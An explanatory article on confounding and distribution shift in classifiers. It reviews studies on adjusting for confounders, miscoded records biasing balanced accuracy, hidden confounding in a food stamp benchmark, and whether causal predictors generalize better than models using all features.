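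They tested it on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles. By choosing which users to include, they made the correlation between gender and city differ between the training and test data. When the correlation differed greatly, the stronger adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When it didn't differ, the adjustment lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

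Confounding shifts also occurred without any such selection. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as a possibly confounding topic. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right (1 is perfect). The ordinary classifier scored 0.785 when the correlation between topic and party was the same in the training and test data, and 0.64 when it was 0.4 lower in the test data. In the second case, the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher.

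The adjustment can do little if the confounder and the label always occur together. The Liberals governed in one Canadian parliament and the Conservatives in a later one. A classifier trained only on speeches from the first can't learn whether a phrase is typical of Liberals or of governing parties. With just five examples from the later parliament, discarding most of the old data beat adjusting by 5 to 15 points. Adjusting worked better once there were 58 examples.

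Adjusting for a variable z can also be pointless when z is barely related to the feature x. In a linear model, leaving out z changes the slope of x by β · δ, where β is how strongly z is linked to the label y and δ is how strongly z is linked to x. Online reviews barely reveal the reviewer's gender, so δ is close to zero. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether such reviews were positive, adjusting for gender slightly lowered F1.

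### A record with mistakes

Suppose a clerk enters the wrong scanner for a random 20% of the images in the two-scanner collection. Among 500 sick patients, 450 really come from scanner A and 50 from scanner B, but the record looks like this:

| Recorded scanner | Really from A | Really from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 10 | 370 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 130 |

An evaluator who balances the test set on this record gives the two rows equal weight. The scanner reader flags every image that really comes from A, so it detects 360/370, or 97%, of the first row and 90/130, or 69%, of the second. The average is 83%. The healthy patients give the same figure, so the scanner reader's balanced accuracy is 83%, although it would be 50% with a correct record. Even rare mistakes matter:

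| Images with the wrong scanner recorded | Scanner reader's accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% |

Checking the balance would not reveal the problem, because the recorded scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis. Better records would remove the 33-point error, so it is statistical bias, like the one from noisy selection frequencies in ImageNet-v2. This bias leaves confounding in a score that was supposed to be free of it.

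If the evaluator knows how often the clerk is wrong, a better analysis can remove the error without correcting any individual record. With an error rate of 20%, 370 recorded cases from A imply 450 real ones, which gives the numbers in the first table. Let a be the share of sick patients that the classifier flags on scanner A, and b the share on scanner B. The classifier flags 360 patients in the first row and 90 in the second, so

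360a + 10b = 360

90a + 40b = 90

The solution is a = 1 and b = 0, and the balanced average is 50%. This calculation requires the right error rate, and it requires the clerk's mistakes to be unrelated to the classifier's answers once the real scanner and the diagnosis are known. An evaluator who assumed an error rate of 10% would get a balanced average of 77%.

### Predicting the confounder

Twitter profiles don't state a user's gender. Landeiro and Culotta inferred it from first names for their main experiments, but many confounders are harder to determine. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), they therefore trained a second classifier to predict gender from users' tweets and used its predictions in the adjustment.

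They first deliberately corrupted the gender labels to show how much mistakes matter. On test data where gender and city were much less correlated than in the training data, adjusting for the correct gender raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but this gain shrank quickly as they added mistakes. The adjusted classifier also became less robust, with the standard deviation of its F1 rising from 0.028 with correct labels to 0.062 with 20% of them wrong.

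Mistakes in z make it look less closely related to y than it is, which statisticians call attenuation bias. The adjustment then gives too little weight to z and leaves too much with the words that reveal it. Landeiro and Culotta estimate the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

r = r′ · √(1 + Vₑ / V_z)

Vₑ is the variance of the mistakes, which they estimate by testing the gender classifier on people whose gender they know. V_z is the variance of the predicted genders minus Vₑ. For the clerk's records, r′ is 0.48, Vₑ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The formula gives 0.48 × 5/3 = 0.8, which is the true correlation between scanner and diagnosis.

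Next, they change some of the predicted genders until their correlation with city matches the estimate. They try to change the predictions most likely to be wrong, which is essential. In the scanner example, 130 sick patients are recorded under B. Changing the record to A for a random 80 of them, and doing the reverse for the healthy, would produce a correlation of 0.8. But the scanner reader would still score 81% after balancing, because many of the changes would be wrong and many of the old mistakes would remain.

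This may be why the method needs a fairly good gender classifier. The table shows the standard deviation of the city classifier's F1 across confounding shifts, so a lower number means a more robust classifier. "Thresholding" is a simpler method that drops users whose predicted gender is uncertain.

| F1 of the gender classifier | No correction | Thresholding | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
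| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

Matching the correlation improved F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts when it used the best gender classifier, which was wrong about 20% of the time. It did about as well as adjusting for the users' actual gender. When the gender classifier's F1 was below about 0.65, the correction did more harm than good. On a second task, predicting whether Twitter users smoke, adjusting for gender lowered F1 by about 5 points when there was no shift, even when the adjustment used their actual gender.

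### A hidden cause of food stamp use

In many datasets, the confounder isn't recorded and researchers have no examples from which to learn to predict it. One widely used benchmark asks a program to predict which US households receive food stamps, a benefit for buying food, and tests it on a different part of the country. Reddy and colleagues suggest local economic conditions as a possible hidden confounder, since these affect both household incomes and the need for food stamps. (They got their list of possible confounders from the language model GPT-4o and did not measure them.)

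As mentioned at the start, a change in one hidden cause can shift the inputs, the labels and their relation all at once. If u is the hidden cause, the reason is that

P(x, y) = Σ P(u) · P(x, y | u)

The last factor can be the same everywhere while P(u) changes. Suppose that where the local economy is weak, 60% of households have a low income, and food stamps go to 50% of these and 10% of the others. Where it is strong, 20% have a low income, and food stamps go to 30% of these and 5% of the others. Two states differ only in how many of their households live in weak local economies:

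| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Households in weak local economies | 80% | 20% |
| Households with a low income | 52% | 28% |
| Households receiving food stamps | 29% | 15% |
| Low-income households receiving food stamps | 48% | 39% |

The states treat households with the same income in the same kind of economy identically, but a researcher who sees only the last three rows might conclude that the rules for getting food stamps differ between the states.

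The relation between inputs and labels can even reverse, which is known as Simpson's paradox. In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, x = 0.3u and y = x − 2u, with random noise added to both. The training data come from two environments, and u averages −2 in the first and 2 in the second. The average of x therefore rises from −0.6 to 0.6, while the average of y falls from 3.4 to −3.4. Within each environment y can still rise with x, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards.

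That downward line is badly wrong about interventions, because raising x by one unit would raise y by one unit, but it can still predict well. In a new environment where u averages 4, x averages 1.2 and y averages −6.8. If there is little noise, the line predicts about −6.8, while the causal rule y = x predicts 1.2, which is 8 units too high. The line works because x still carries information about u, and it would fail if someone set x independently of u.

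A model can get both right if it is also given the average of x in each environment, x̄. Since u is about x̄ / 0.3, the model can learn that y is about x − 6.7x̄. Reddy and colleagues found that adding such summary statistics recovered the correct upward slope within environments. Calculating x̄ requires several cases from the new environment, but not their labels.

Adding another variable influenced by u reduced the error further. Such a stand-in is a noisy measurement of the confounder, and averaging many of them can give an accurate one. Suppose each stand-in equals 0.1u plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single stand-in determines u only to within about 5 units, but the average of 20 determines it to within about 1.1. In the simulations, the error fell as the number of stand-ins rose from 0 to 20.

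### Causal variables against all variables

These examples help explain a surprising result from 2024. If causes keep the same effects everywhere, a classifier that uses only the causes of an outcome should do better on a new population than one that uses every available feature. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 datasets about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

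Researchers sorted the variables in each dataset using earlier studies. For predicting diabetes, the "causal" variables included education and past smoking. The "arguably causal" set added obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. The full set also included high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes can cause. They trained many kinds of model on each set and tested them both on the population the training data came from and on a different one, such as another region or ethnic group.

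In all 16 datasets, the models with all variables were the most accurate in both populations, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of the causal models in 7 datasets. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one dataset, on predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. A model that always makes the same prediction can look perfectly robust if that outcome is equally common in both populations.

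The comparison is somewhat unfair to causal models because Nastl and Hardt chose the causal variables so cautiously. To predict deaths in hospital, they used 5 of 7,491 variables. In 7 of the 16 datasets, the causal models did little more than predict the more common label. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model with all the real causes would do. But researchers seldom have all the causes, so the result is still relevant in practice.

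Reddy and colleagues explain it by hidden confounding. If an important cause is missing, other variables can stand in for it, whether or not they are causes themselves. They repeated the comparison with fewer datasets and methods, and obtained these average accuracies on new populations:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
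| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The last three methods are designed for distribution shift, but none beat the boosted trees. Nearly all of the trees' improvement came from adding the arguably causal variables. Adding the rest helped by only 0.3 points and made three of the five methods slightly worse. Many of the arguably causal variables may be real causes that Nastl and Hardt left out of the first set to be safe. These averages are therefore weak evidence that non-causal stand-ins matter much.

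Nastl and Hardt have more direct evidence that non-causal variables can help. Five of their datasets contain variables that are probably effects of the outcome. Models using only these variables predicted no better than a constant answer in the original population, and in two datasets they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding these variables to models that used the causal variables improved accuracy on the new population in all five datasets.

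There is less convincing evidence that hidden confounding is the reason. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the relation between inputs and labels varies between environments in eight datasets, measured as the information the environment gives about the label once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no label this can't exceed 1 bit, but they report about 2 bits for seven of the datasets, so their estimates must contain a large statistical bias. The relation could also vary for reasons other than hidden confounding, such as different eligibility rules.

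They also offer a proof that, under hidden confounding shift, good prediction depends on learning separate relations for each environment. For inputs X that cause the label Y, it assumes that knowing Y strengthens the association between X and the environment E, or leaves it unchanged, while knowing X weakens the association between Y and E, or leaves it unchanged. But these two changes are always equal:

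I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E) = I(Y; E | X) − I(Y; E)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Both assumptions can hold only if both changes are zero, so the proof covers a special case. The simulations are better support for the idea that stand-ins can help.

### How large a shift it takes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of Nastl and Hardt's datasets on which the causal models did especially badly. Many of the non-causal variables had almost the same relation to the outcome in both populations, while some of those labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in predicting income, had quite different relations. Either some variables were misclassified or there were unmeasured confounders. In both cases, the benchmarks don't test what happens when causal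 relations stay the same and non-causal ones change.

Machlanski and colleagues simulated that situation with the formula

y = ax + s · (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal variable and r a set of non-causal ones. In training, s is 1. When s was also 1 in the test, the model with all variables won. When s was −1, so that the non-causal relations reversed, the causal model won.

The formula also shows when the causal model predicts better. Suppose x and r are unrelated, there is plenty of training data, and the non-causal variables contribute a variance of B to y in training. Excluding noise, the squared test error is (1 − s)² · B for the model with all variables and s² · B for the causal model. These are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal model does better only if the non-causal relations lose more than half of their strength. Salaudeen (2024) similarly concludes in *On Domain Generalization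 Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that benchmarks are good tests of causal methods only if misleading correlations reverse or weaken enough outside the training data.

A classifier that uses a non-causal variable is therefore not necessarily fragile. High blood pressure doesn't cause diabetes, but it can help detect diabetes in a new region as long as the two remain associated there. Nastl and Hardt's results show that such associations often held despite the differences between the populations in their datasets. They provide little evidence about larger changes, such as the reversed colours in Colored MNIST or a hospital replacing its scanners.

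A few labelled cases from the new population can help developers choose between a causal model and one that uses more features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this choice for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, a model of skin cancer could use only causes, such as sun exposure, or add a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ between two groups of patients.

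They prove that if two candidate models differ by Δ in their expected squared error on the new population, no method can reliably pick the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ labelled cases. Their own method needs about that many, if there is enough original data and the two populations' inputs are not too different. Comparing the models' errors on the new cases may require about 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.01 would require about 100 cases with their method and up to 10,000 with the simple comparison. The difference in error tends to be larger when the new population differs greatly from the old one, so that is when causal knowledge is most useful and the better model is easiest to identify.
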